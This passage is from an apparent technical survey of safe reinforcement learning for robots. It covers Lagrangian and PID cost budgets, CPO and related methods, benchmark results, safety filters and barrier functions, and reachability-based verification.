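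The right learning rate for the Lagrange multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the multiplier must be 10 times larger to have the same effect, so the old learning rate is 10 times too low. Stooke and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Agents with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 then learned almost identically.

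PID control adds settings, and it seems more sensitive to them when there are several budgets. *LOCU* (2026) tested a range of settings on a task with several constraints, and only a narrow range kept costs steadily at their limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are both special cases of this controller.

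A limit that applies in every state needs a different Lagrange multiplier for each state, usually produced by a neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a network makes the oscillations worse and can spread high multipliers to safe states near hazards. In a crowded layout, that could keep the robot out of a gap it is allowed to use. The paper adds a penalty that responds to a violation before the multiplier has adjusted.

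### Other ways to apply the budget

**CPO.** Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, build the limit into each policy update. The update looks for the highest estimated reward among policies that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within the limit. "Close" means that the KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed, averages at most $\delta$. If the current policy meets the limit, the next one satisfies

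$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. This is a weak guarantee. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound allows an excess of 140, although a discounted indicator cost can never total more than 100. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) extends the method to teams of agents and keeps the recovery step mentioned earlier, which only reduces cost.

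**FOCOPS** splits each policy update into two steps (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). It first finds a good policy that meets the constraint, whether or not the neural network can represent it, and then trains the network to match that policy as closely as possible. It needs only ordinary gradients, whereas CPO needs computationally intensive second-order calculations.

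P3O penalizes only cost above the budget, so an agent just under the budget has no reason to move further below it. Hazra and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable near the budget. Their version gives a small bonus for staying under budget, which levels off so that the agent gains little from extreme caution. P3O's penalty can also take a long time to build up. In CRAX, the penalty factor starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% at a time, so it takes 60 increases to reach 3.

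**CRPO** uses no multiplier and only switches between improving reward and reducing cost, as described earlier. The cost therefore tends to hover around the limit, sometimes slightly above it. Hao and colleagues avoid switching. When the reward and safety gradients conflict, their method removes the part of each that opposes the other and follows a mixture of what remains.

**Sauté**, the method described earlier that penalizes the agent once its remaining budget runs out, was very sensitive to the discount factor for the budget in CRAX. On the easiest Goal task, Tomilin and colleagues got no usable agent with a factor of either 0.95 or 0.999. The first gave a reward of 36.9 at a cost of 99.8, and the second gave a reward of −0.6 at a cost of 0.2.

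### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues ran the first large comparison on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds for each environment. They divided each return by unconstrained PPO's return, and each violation (the amount by which average cost exceeded 25) by PPO's violation. Doggo is the suite's four-legged robot.

| Method | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Violation, Doggo |
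|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the violation but kept only a quarter to a third of the return. CPO failed to meet the limit almost everywhere, which Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors. This result contradicted the 2017 paper, where CPO outperformed a Lagrangian method. The later experiments used harder environments and left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 experiments had used to shape the cost.

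Doggo could learn to walk and reach goals when there were no constraints. The Lagrangian methods got a reasonable return with the simplest robot, but almost none with Doggo, which had to learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time. Stooke and colleagues later got good returns from Doggo with PID control, but they also used cost limits of 50 to 200 and a network with memory, so the improvement may not be due to the controller alone.

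### Results on CRAX

More recently, Tomilin and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. A method "wins" a task if it earns the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25.

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Tasks within budget | At level 1 | At level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 25% | 0% |
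| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 88% | 25% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 88% | 100% |
| PPO with PID | 1 | 79% | 100% | 88% |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% | 38% | 12% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 62% | 75% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 75% | 88% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 75% | 38% |

The fixed penalty, which subtracts cost from reward, was nearly always enough to keep the agent within budget at the first level, but rarely at the third. This would be expected if harder layouts require a larger penalty per unit of cost.

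The success rates exaggerate the gap between PPO-Lagrangian (96%) and CRPO (58%). PPO-Lagrangian's successes include the hardest version of Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground, even though it earned a reward of 0.0 there at a cost of 1.4. Seven of CRPO's ten failures were at most 1.3 over the cost limit.

FOCOPS and P3O seem to be the best algorithms to try first on tasks with forbidden regions on a floor. On the hardest Goal task, P3O earned a reward of 56.0 at a cost of 23.5 and FOCOPS earned 63.6 at a cost of 26.6, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 7.0. Unconstrained PPO earned only 25.7, so its reward is not always an upper limit on what constrained agents can earn. However, FOCOPS barely learned some of the walking tasks.

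The ranking also depends on settings unrelated to safety. PPO's clipping parameter limits how far one update can change the policy. On the easiest Push task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, with costs still close to 25. FOCOPS, which had led with a reward of about 50, doesn't use this parameter.

Final scores also don't measure safety during training. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight easiest tasks, but it exceeded the limit by the most during training on every task except Circle. PPO with PID exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded it.

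Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to all three on every task. Its reward fell more steeply as the limit tightened. The slippery grid showed a similar pattern, with each safer route losing more return per hazard step avoided than the one before.

### How a region shapes exploration

Without a map or a model, an agent learns that a region is costly only by entering it. Ray and colleagues point out that methods that discard old data must keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning from them. When violations stop, the new data contain no cost, the multiplier falls, and the agent may start entering the region again.

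The penalty λ per hazard step matters most at the start of training, when the agent can't yet do the task. Suppose the goal is worth 10, and an untrained agent reaches it on 5% of its trips and spends 2 steps on hazards per trip. A trip is then worth $0.5 - 2\lambda$ on average, so the agent does better by standing still whenever λ is above 0.25. For a trained agent that always reaches the goal with 0.2 hazard steps, the trip is worthwhile whenever λ is below 50. In the worked example, the first update set λ to 1.75, which is high enough to make an untrained agent stand still even though a trained one would still make the trip. This may well be what happened to Doggo, although the published scores alone aren't enough to prove it.

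A low early penalty has the opposite risk. The agent learns to cross the hazard and then seldom tries another route. When the penalty rises, it may reduce its cost by making fewer trips instead of finding the detour. TRPO-Lag's behaviour in Circle2D fits this account, since it kept driving through the region at nearly twice the cost limit.

Rewarding the agent for keeping its actions varied helps against both. The entropy coefficient sets the strength of this reward. On the easiest Push task, raising it from 0 to 0.005 and then to 0.02 increased PPO-Lagrangian's task reward from 4.7 to 25.3 and then to 70.1. The cost stayed at about 25 and the budget was the same, so the agents differed in how well they had learned to use it. FOCOPS did worse at 0.02, so the best value depends on the method.

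Dense hazards make this harder because the agent incurs many costs before it first reaches the goal. PPO-Lagrangian earned 35% of PPO's return on the first constrained level of Safety Gym but only 13% on the second, and TRPO-Lagrangian fell from 51% of PPO's return to 15%. PPO trained on the same layouts, so a harder task alone doesn't explain the drop.

### Curricula and transfer

One response is to let the agent learn the task before it faces the full constraint. Tomilin and colleagues tried two versions of this on level 3, the hardest level, of several CRAX tasks. In the curriculum version, the agent spent a third of its training steps on each of levels 1, 2 and 3, in that order. In the transfer version, it trained on level 3 without any constraint for half of its steps, then with a safe method for the rest.

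| Task | Curriculum | Transfer from an unconstrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reach | Helped every method except PPO with PID | All methods except FOCOPS went over the limit |
| Pathway | Helped | Helped |
| Height | Helped | No improvement |

In Pathway, a two-legged robot has to walk without stepping on hazards. Agents that trained on it directly were too cautious and left much of their budget unused, while those that could already walk made better use of it. In Reach, the arm had learned to sweep across hazards during unconstrained training, and most safe methods couldn't correct this in the remaining training steps. Transfer therefore seems most promising when the agent lacks a basic skill such as walking, and least promising when the unconstrained solution itself violates the constraint. It also requires a simulator, since the agent ignores safety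 for half of its training.

A curriculum seems the safer first choice for a crowded floor, although the result on Goal shows that it can make no difference.

### Exploring outward from safe behaviour

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, start from the opposite end, with some policies that are already known to be safe. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the state, together with an estimate of where that model is unreliable. In the first stage it ignores the task and looks for experience that would improve the model:

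$$\max_\pi\; \text{(model uncertainty along the path)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f \in Q} J_c(\pi, f) \le d,$$

where $Q$ contains every model that is still plausible. The agent is therefore curious about what it doesn't know but assumes the worst about cost.

Suppose five plausible models predict costs of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 40 for a route past a hazard. The average of 19 is within a limit of 25, but the agent rejects the route because one model predicts 40. It explores nearby, where all five predictions are within the limit, and learns how far it slides when it brakes. If the predictions for the route then narrow to between 12 and 17, the agent can take it. In the second stage, the agent maximizes reward under the same worst-case limit. An agent that only pursued reward might never collect the data needed to bring the predictions for the best route within the limit.

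As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an idealized version of their method stays within the limit in every episode. The proof needs a safe starting policy, a well-calibrated model and a known cost function that changes gradually. A depth cost can change gradually, but an indicator cost jumps at the region's edge. Because the cost function is known, the agent knows where the region is but is uncertain about its own movement.

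In two simple balancing tasks, the method incurred no cost while learning but earned less reward afterward than a version that relied on the average model, which violated the constraint. For Safety Gym tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the safe starting policy with 200,000 steps of data collection during which safety did not count. The agent then violated constraints far less than three other methods did and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On three tasks with a reward only at the goal, it did much better than a version without the curiosity stage. These results are good evidence for seeking out information within a safe set, but the strict guarantee does not apply to the camera version.

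The 2026 method from Li and colleagues applies a similar limit to single actions, without a model of the world. It shifts each action toward higher estimated reward, but stops where the predicted cost reaches the limit. If the predicted cost is 22, the limit is 25, and a full shift would add 6, the agent makes half the shift. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, the agent shifts only in directions that lower it. The method relies on the cost critic, so control is weak early in training, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

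### Reading the learning curves

Plots of return, cost and the multiplier over training often point to the problem, although most patterns have more than one possible cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost swings around the limit and the multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind | The multiplier only adds up past excesses | Add a proportional term |
| Cost is steady, but the multiplier jumps between extremes and return stalls | The multiplier's learning rate is too high | Lower it |
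| Cost and return are both near zero | The price rose before the agent could do the task | An easier level first, or a slower multiplier |
| Cost stays over the limit while the multiplier keeps rising | The agent can't sense the region, or has stopped trying other routes | Check the sensors, then encourage varied actions |
| Cost is within the limit and the multiplier never leaves zero | The limit doesn't constrain the agent | Compare with an unconstrained agent, then tighten the limit |
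| The critic predicts a cost within the limit, but the measured cost is over it | The stored data contain too few violations | Replay violations more often |
| Cost is at the limit, but return is low | Poor general settings, or a constraint that is truly expensive | Tune clipping and entropy |
| Some seeds cross the region and others stop short of it | Training settles on whichever route it finds first | More varied actions or starting positions |

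When the cost stays over the limit and the multiplier keeps rising, the agent may not have found a safe route, or it may be unable to sense the hazards. The designer can distinguish these causes by starting some episodes partway along a safe route. If the agent then learns to use that route, the problem was exploration. If it still drives into hazards whenever the layout changes, it probably can't sense them, and a larger multiplier won't fix that.

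## Blocking actions that lead into the region

A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and changes or forbids any that would lead into the region, whereas costs and penalties leave the final choice to the agent. Unlike a wall, the filter has to intervene before the robot reaches the edge, because a moving robot can't stop instantly.

### States that are already lost

Suppose a robot drives straight toward a keep-out zone at 2 m/s, can't steer, and can slow down by at most 1 m/s². It needs $v^2/2b = 2^2/2 = 2$ m to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its maximum deceleration. If the edge is 1.5 m away, the robot is still outside the zone, but no action can keep it out. Even under full braking, it crosses the edge at 1 m/s.

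Let $x$ be the distance to the edge. The robot can still stop in time from the states in

$$S = \Big\{(x, v) : x \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}\Big\}.$$

This is a control-invariant set, because from every state in it some action leads to another state in it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the next state be outside the forbidden region. A robot that acts ten times a second meets that condition at 1.5 m, although it is certain to enter the zone a second later.

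The filter needs a test $\varphi(s, a)$ that returns 1 if it can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) allows this test to reject some safe actions but never to accept an unsafe one. If the robot starts in the control-invariant set and every accepted action keeps it there, it stays safe for the whole episode. This holds only if the model covers everything the real robot might do. If a wet floor cuts the robot's braking deceleration to 0.8 m/s², its stopping distance grows to 2.5 m, and a filter designed for a dry floor brakes too late.

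The set has a simple formula for a robot on a straight line, but for most systems a program has to compute it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the forbidden region over a grid of states, marking every state from which entry is unavoidable under the worst disturbance. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a grid for four variables has 100 million points, and a grid for six has a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four state variables.

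Finding a smaller invariant set in advance takes less computation. At each step, the filter computes a region containing every state the robot could reach next and checks that this region lies inside the set. The filter can also simulate a backup controller, such as full braking, from the next state onward. It accepts the proposed action if the backup would still keep the robot out of the forbidden region.

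### Three ways to change an action

Suppose the robot is 2.1 m from the edge at 2 m/s and chooses an acceleration $a$ between −1 and 1 m/s² every 0.1 s. After one step,

$$x' = 1.9 - 0.005a, \qquad v' = 2 + 0.1a.$$

The next state is in the control-invariant set if $x' \ge v'^2/2$, which holds when $a$ is at most about −0.49. Only a quarter of the action range is safe, and the agent's proposed action of 0.2 is outside it.

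Action replacement discards an unsafe proposal and executes something else:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s, a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The replacement $\psi(s)$ can be a fixed failsafe (here, full braking at −1) or a random choice from the safe actions. A filter with a failsafe is the easiest to build because it only has to check one action and needs only one safe alternative.

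Action projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\hat a} \|\hat a - a\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1.$$

In the example, this gives −0.49. The program has to solve this problem at every step, and Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left it without a solution. A projection filter therefore needs a fallback, such as the failsafe action.

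Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. With a list of actions, the filter sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s, a')\, \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

With a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues compress the full range $[a_{\min}, a_{\max}]$ into the safe range $[l, u]$:

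$$a_{\text{exec}} = l + (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{u - l}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}.$$

The proposal of 0.2 then becomes −0.70. Compression also changes proposals that were already safe, such as −0.8, which becomes −0.95. The published version requires the safe actions to form a box with the same center as the full range. The braking example doesn't meet this condition, but the formula still works for a single interval. With several action variables, the safe set is often not a box, and the largest box inside it can leave out many safe actions.

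### A barrier around a circular zone

A control barrier function turns the shape of a region into a limit on the action, which makes projection quick to compute. Take a robot at position $p$ that directly controls its velocity $u$, and a circular keep-out zone with center $c$ and radius $R$. Let

$$h(p) = \|p - c\|^2 - R^2,$$

which is positive outside the zone. The filter requires

$$\dot h = 2(p - c)\cdot u \;\ge\; -\alpha h,$$

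where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Under this condition, $h$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never reaches zero. The robot may approach quickly from far away but has to slow down near the edge.

Put the zone's center at the origin and use the 0.45 m radius from the earlier hazard example, which includes the robot's body and a margin. The robot is at $(-0.75, 0)$ and proposes a velocity of $(1, 0.2)$ m/s, almost straight at the center. With $\alpha = 2$ per second:

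1. $h = 0.75^2 - 0.45^2 = 0.36$, so $\dot h$ must be at least $-0.72$.
2. The proposal gives $\dot h = 2 \times (-0.75) \times 1 = -1.5$, which breaks the condition.
3. The condition reduces to $-1.5\,u_x \ge -0.72$, so $u_x$ can be at most 0.48.
4. The nearest permitted velocity is $(0.48, 0.2)$.

For any position and proposal, with $g = 2(p - c)$, the filter executes

$$u_{\text{exec}} = u + \max\Big(0,\; \frac{-\alpha h - g \cdot u}{\|g\|^2}\Big)\, g.$$

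The filter slows the robot's approach to the region without changing its sideways motion. A robot heading straight for the center has no sideways motion, so it slows down and eventually stops at the edge. The agent still has to learn to go around the region. The proof assumes that the filter updates continuously, but a real filter updates at intervals, so it needs a small extra margin.

Sign conventions differ between papers, and a wrong sign breaks the filter. Krasowski and colleagues print the condition as $\dot h \ge \alpha(h)$, without the minus sign. If positive $h$ means safe, the robot in the example would have to back away at 0.48 m/s or more, and standing still would violate the condition. Other papers count $h \le 0$ as safe, which changes the correct condition to $\dot h \le -\alpha h$. Testing two cases catches most mistakes. A robot standing still outside the zone should satisfy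 the condition, and one moving fast toward a nearby edge should violate it.

The circular barrier doesn't work directly for a robot that controls its acceleration, because $\dot h$ then depends only on the current velocity, which the action can't change immediately. A barrier built from the stopping distance solves this. For the braking robot, $h = x - v^2/2$ gives

$$a \le -1 + \frac{\alpha h}{v}.$$

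At 2 m/s with $\alpha = 2$, the robot may not speed up once it is within 3 m of the edge, and at 2.1 m it must brake at 0.9 m/s² or more. The earlier test of the next state allowed braking as gentle as 0.49 m/s² at that distance. A barrier function therefore intervenes earlier and more gradually, and a larger $\alpha$ delays the braking.

### How filtering changes exploration

Suppose the agent chooses from five accelerations, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 10%. At 2.1 m from the edge, only the first two are safe, so the filter has to block 60% of the proposed actions.

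| Filter | Executes −1 | Executes −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failsafe replacement | 70% | 30% |
| Random replacement | 40% | 60% |
| Projection | 10% | 90% |
| Masking | 25% | 75% |

Projection moves every unsafe proposed action to the boundary of the safe set, so the agent gathers most of its experience there. Random replacement spreads the probability of unsafe actions evenly over the safe ones, which encourages exploration but weakens the agent's learned preferences. Masking preserves the agent's relative preferences among safe actions, such as a three-to-one preference for gentle braking.

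The choice also affects which actions are safe at the next step. If the robot brakes at 0.49 m/s², it lands on the edge of the control-invariant set, where full braking is the only safe action left. If it brakes fully, it keeps about 10 cm to spare and has more safe actions to choose from afterward. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projection shrank the set of safe actions in this way after a few unsafe proposals in a row. They suggest projecting to a point inside the boundary, at a distance learned during training.

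None of these filters gives the agent any experience of the region's interior. That is their purpose on a real machine, but in a simulator it deprives the agent of information about why the region matters.

### Which action the agent should learn from

When the filter overrides an action, the designer has to decide which action to record. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate at 0.2 and the filter brakes at −1. There are four options:

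- Record the proposal with the reward that followed. The agent then learns that proposing to accelerate near the edge is harmless, because the robot always brakes.
- Record the proposal and subtract a penalty for the intervention. The agent then has a reason to stop making such proposals.
- Record the braking action that the robot executed. This describes the physics correctly, but the agent learns nothing about its own proposal.
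- Record both the penalized proposal and the executed action.

When a blocked action is replaced, training on the executed action is a problem for on-policy methods such as PPO, which assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions. Off-policy methods such as SAC can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. If Q-learning uses masking, the agent should also consider only safe actions when it estimates the value of the next state. Otherwise the estimate can include rewards from actions the agent will never be able to take.

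Hamilton and colleagues describe another possibility, which they did not test. When the filter blocks an action, a model estimates what would have happened, and the agent also learns from that estimate. The agent would then get information about the region without entering it, provided the model is accurate there.

### A comparison of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues tested random replacement, projection and masking on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane. They used five versions of standard learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All the filters relied on the same control-invariant set. Every filtered agent stayed safe throughout training, while the unfiltered agents kept violating the constraints even after their learning leveled off.

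On the drone task, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it intervened less often than projection. The figure for masking isn't comparable because it compares the sizes of sets of safe actions instead of counting interventions. Penalizing interventions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and its reward was higher than the average for the unfiltered agents. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, particularly for PPO. Replacement usually changes the action more, so the recorded action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen.

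These results support failsafe or random replacement with a penalty as a first choice. However, both tasks involve staying near a balance point, with no obstacle to go around. If there were an obstacle, an agent that always brakes at its edge might never find the detour. The box-shaped safe set may also have made masking perform worse on the drone.

### Removing the filter from 880 agents

A filter can hide an agent's mistakes as well as prevent them. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 setups, to test whether agents come to depend on run time assurance, the aerospace term for safety filtering. Each agent either balanced a pendulum or docked a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The study covered two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and four filters. Two filters switched to a backup controller, a form of replacement, and two made the smallest safe correction,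 a form of projection. In each pair, one filter used a set computed in advance and the other simulated the backup controller.

Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents in five ways: without a filter, without a filter but with a penalty for violations, with a filter alone, with a filter and a penalty for interventions, and with a filter while recording the executed action. After training, they ran each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

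In the docking tasks, the filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches:

$$v \le 0.2 + 0.00205\,d,$$

with $v$ in m/s and the distance $d$ in meters. The limit is 0.41 m/s at 100 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m, where the docking region begins. The simulator counts anything above 0.2 m/s inside that region as a crash, so obeying the limit doesn't guarantee a successful docking.

These are the results for PPO in two dimensions with a backup controller and a set computed in advance:

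| Training | Success with filter | Success without | Violations per run without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked almost as often when the filter was removed, but they broke a speed limit on about two thirds of their steps. They had learned to dock but relied on the filter to keep them within the speed limit. Testing whether agents depend on a filter therefore requires counting violations as well as successes.

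Dependence was more obvious with the filter that simulated its backup. When Hamilton and colleagues removed this filter in two dimensions, success fell from 92% to 34% for agents trained without a penalty and from 73% to 46% for agents trained with one. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about as well without the filter (92%) as with it (89%). Results also varied between random seeds, so a penalty makes dependence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

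Recording the executed action was the worst choice for PPO. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. SAC had no such trouble on the pendulum, which fits Krasowski and colleagues' advice to record executed actions only with off-policy methods. In the two-dimensional task above, SAC almost never docked, with or without a filter. The rewards for the docking tasks were chosen with PPO in mind, so the docking results are weak evidence of which algorithm suits filtering better.

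Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward matters more than safe exploration. Across their study, training without a filter but with a penalty for violations was consistently among the best options. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions, preferably one that switches to a backup controller and uses a set computed in advance. Such a filter waits until the last moment to intervene, so the agent gets more varied experience.

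### Whether to filter during training

Krasowski and colleagues are more favorable to filtering during training. Their filtered agents started with higher rewards and learned at least as fast as the unfiltered ones. The two studies differ mostly in what they measure. Krasowski and colleagues compare training rewards with the filter in place, and they state that safety is guaranteed only while it stays there. Hamilton and colleagues measure how well the agent performs without the filter, and an agent that does well with the filter can do badly once it is removed.

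If the filter will always be present, training with it is sensible because the agent learns to work within the limits it will face. Dependence on the filter is then mainly a problem if the filter fails or its model is wrong. If the filter won't be present later, training in a simulator with a penalty for violations is safer. A filter can still be added afterward, and in the table above, agents trained this way succeeded about equally often with and without one.

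Some earlier evidence for filtering is weaker than it looks. Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published comparisons and found that some gave the filtered agents easier starting positions or more careful tuning. Others made unfiltered agents learn to recover from crashes that should have ended the episode. Correcting for these differences removed almost all of the claimed improvement.

### Looking two steps ahead in spacecraft docking

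Filters that look only a short way ahead can work well on slow systems. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) considers a spacecraft that must reach a point 3 m outside a keep-out sphere of radius 5 m. It starts 40 to 110 m away on the far side, so the direct route passes through the sphere. A neural network learns to imitate an optimal controller, without reinforcement learning.

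In this simulator, thrust changes the velocity after one step and the position only after two. The filter therefore predicts the position two steps ahead and requires

$$\hat n \cdot r_{t+2} \ge 5 + \delta,$$

where $r_{t+2}$ is the predicted position relative to the sphere's center, $\hat n$ is the outward direction and $\delta$ a margin. It projects the proposed thrust onto this condition and then cuts it to what the thrusters can deliver. Without the filter, even a well-trained network clipped the sphere. With it, the final policy stayed outside on every random seed.

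Jain and Linares call the filter a soft assurance, and it can't always stop the craft in time. It looks two steps ahead, which is 20 seconds, and the thrusters can decelerate the craft at only 0.004 m/s². Ignoring orbital effects, a craft closing at 0.5 m/s needs about 31 m to stop, but the filter first reacts about 10 m from the edge of the margin. By then, stopping in time would take more thrust than the craft has. The lookahead is long enough only at speeds below roughly 0.16 m/s. A craft that takes the full 40 minutes to cover 120 m averages 0.05 m/s, so a good policy stays well within that range. The filter therefore protects against small errors by a policy that keeps the craft slow, but it can't be relied on if the policy approaches much faster.

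### Filtering with a model that is still learning

When the robot's dynamics aren't known exactly, the filter can learn them and allow for prediction error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction a margin of error. Before each action, the filter predicts what would happen if the agent executed that action and a backup controller then took over. It accepts the action only if the whole range of predictions stays safe and ends inside a known control-invariant set.

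If the data so far put the braking robot's deceleration between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s², its stopping distance from 2 m/s is between 1.7 and 2.5 m, and the filter must use 2.5 m. If further data narrow the range to between 0.95 and 1.05 m/s², the filter can let the robot come within about 2.1 m of the region at the same speed.

The method limits the risk at each step and adds these risks up. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%. Demonstrating such small risks by simulation alone would be slow. For a limit of 1 in 100,000 with 99% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 460,000 simulated runs per check. (The paper prints 46,000, which matches a limit ten times looser.)

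The guarantee assumes that:

- the robot starts inside the control-invariant set;
- the backup controller keeps it there under every permitted disturbance;
- the dynamics change smoothly with the state and action;
- the model's margins of error are correct with high probability;
- the predictions are close to a normal distribution.

The fourth assumption failed early in training, when the model had seen little data, and violations occurred. By the end of training, the filtered agent was safe in every test on all ten tasks. Without the filter, the learned policy was still unsafe, even though training had cut off its reward after any violation in simulated runs.

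On the hardest task, a hopping robot, the filter intervened at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright but no other reward, so its perfect safety record was due to the backup controller, not the agent. This can happen with any agent if the control-invariant set is too small, so a designer should report how often the filter intervenes alongside the violation rate.

### Verifying a policy instead of filtering it

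Reachability can also check a finished policy. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the robot's next state, then measures the network's errors on 1,000 recorded runs. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how errors are distributed, uses these errors to put a band around each predicted path. A starting state passes if the whole band avoids the unsafe region for $K$ steps.

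Ma and colleagues test $N$ starting states and bound the probability that the policy stays safe for $K$ steps by

$$\Big(\text{share that pass} - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big)(1 - \alpha)(1 - \delta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that a real path leaves its band, and $\delta$ accounts for testing only a sample of starting states. With the paper's settings of $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the maximum bound is 83%, even if every starting state passes. A smaller $\alpha$ would raise this maximum but widen the bands, so fewer states would pass.

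The theorem assumes that the band is reliable for each starting state separately, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. With the average guarantee, the probability of staying safe is still at least the share of starting states that pass minus $\alpha$, or about 87% here with 95% confidence. Both versions require new starting states to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and neither holds after step $K$ or if someone rearranges the hazards.

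Ma and colleagues also train policies to pass this check. On a pole-balancing task, their policy had a high guaranteed probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps, while no competing method had a useful guarantee beyond 20. Two competing methods did as well on some drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

### Charging for states that are already lost

A learned estimate of which states make a violation unavoidable can also serve as a cost signal. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a car to swerve around obstacles on slippery roads. They combine the distance to the obstacle and the car's stability into one function $h$, where $h \le 0$ means safe. They then train a network on recordings of extreme driving to estimate $V$, the worst value of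 $h$ the car will reach even with the best steering. This avoids the grid that makes exact reachability require so much computation.

The cost is $V/\epsilon$, clipped to between 0 and 1, where $\epsilon$ sets how quickly it rises. For the braking robot at 2 m/s, this cost would start 2 m from the zone instead of at its edge. It would therefore begin at the moment of the mistake, where Massiani and colleagues recommend placing a penalty. Training then keeps the expected total cost within a budget. In simulation and on a real car, the method reached the goal more often than the comparison methods and kept larger safety margins.

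Nothing blocks a dangerous action here, so the agent's safety depends on the training and on the accuracy of $V$. The discounting that makes $V$ learnable also adds an error in the dangerous direction. Without disturbances, the learned value satisfies

$$V(s) = (1 - \gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big\{h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\big\}.$$

Suppose $h$ is −1 now, and every action leads to a permanent violation with $h = 0.5$. The true worst value is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives 0.35, which is still above zero and therefore unsafe. With a factor of 0.6, it gives −0.1, so the state is wrongly classified as safe. This error shrinks as the factor approaches 1, but a designer who uses such a value in a filter should first add a margin, so that the filter intervenes while $V$ is still below zero. Discounting in reach-avoid learning makes the opposite error and rejects some safe states.

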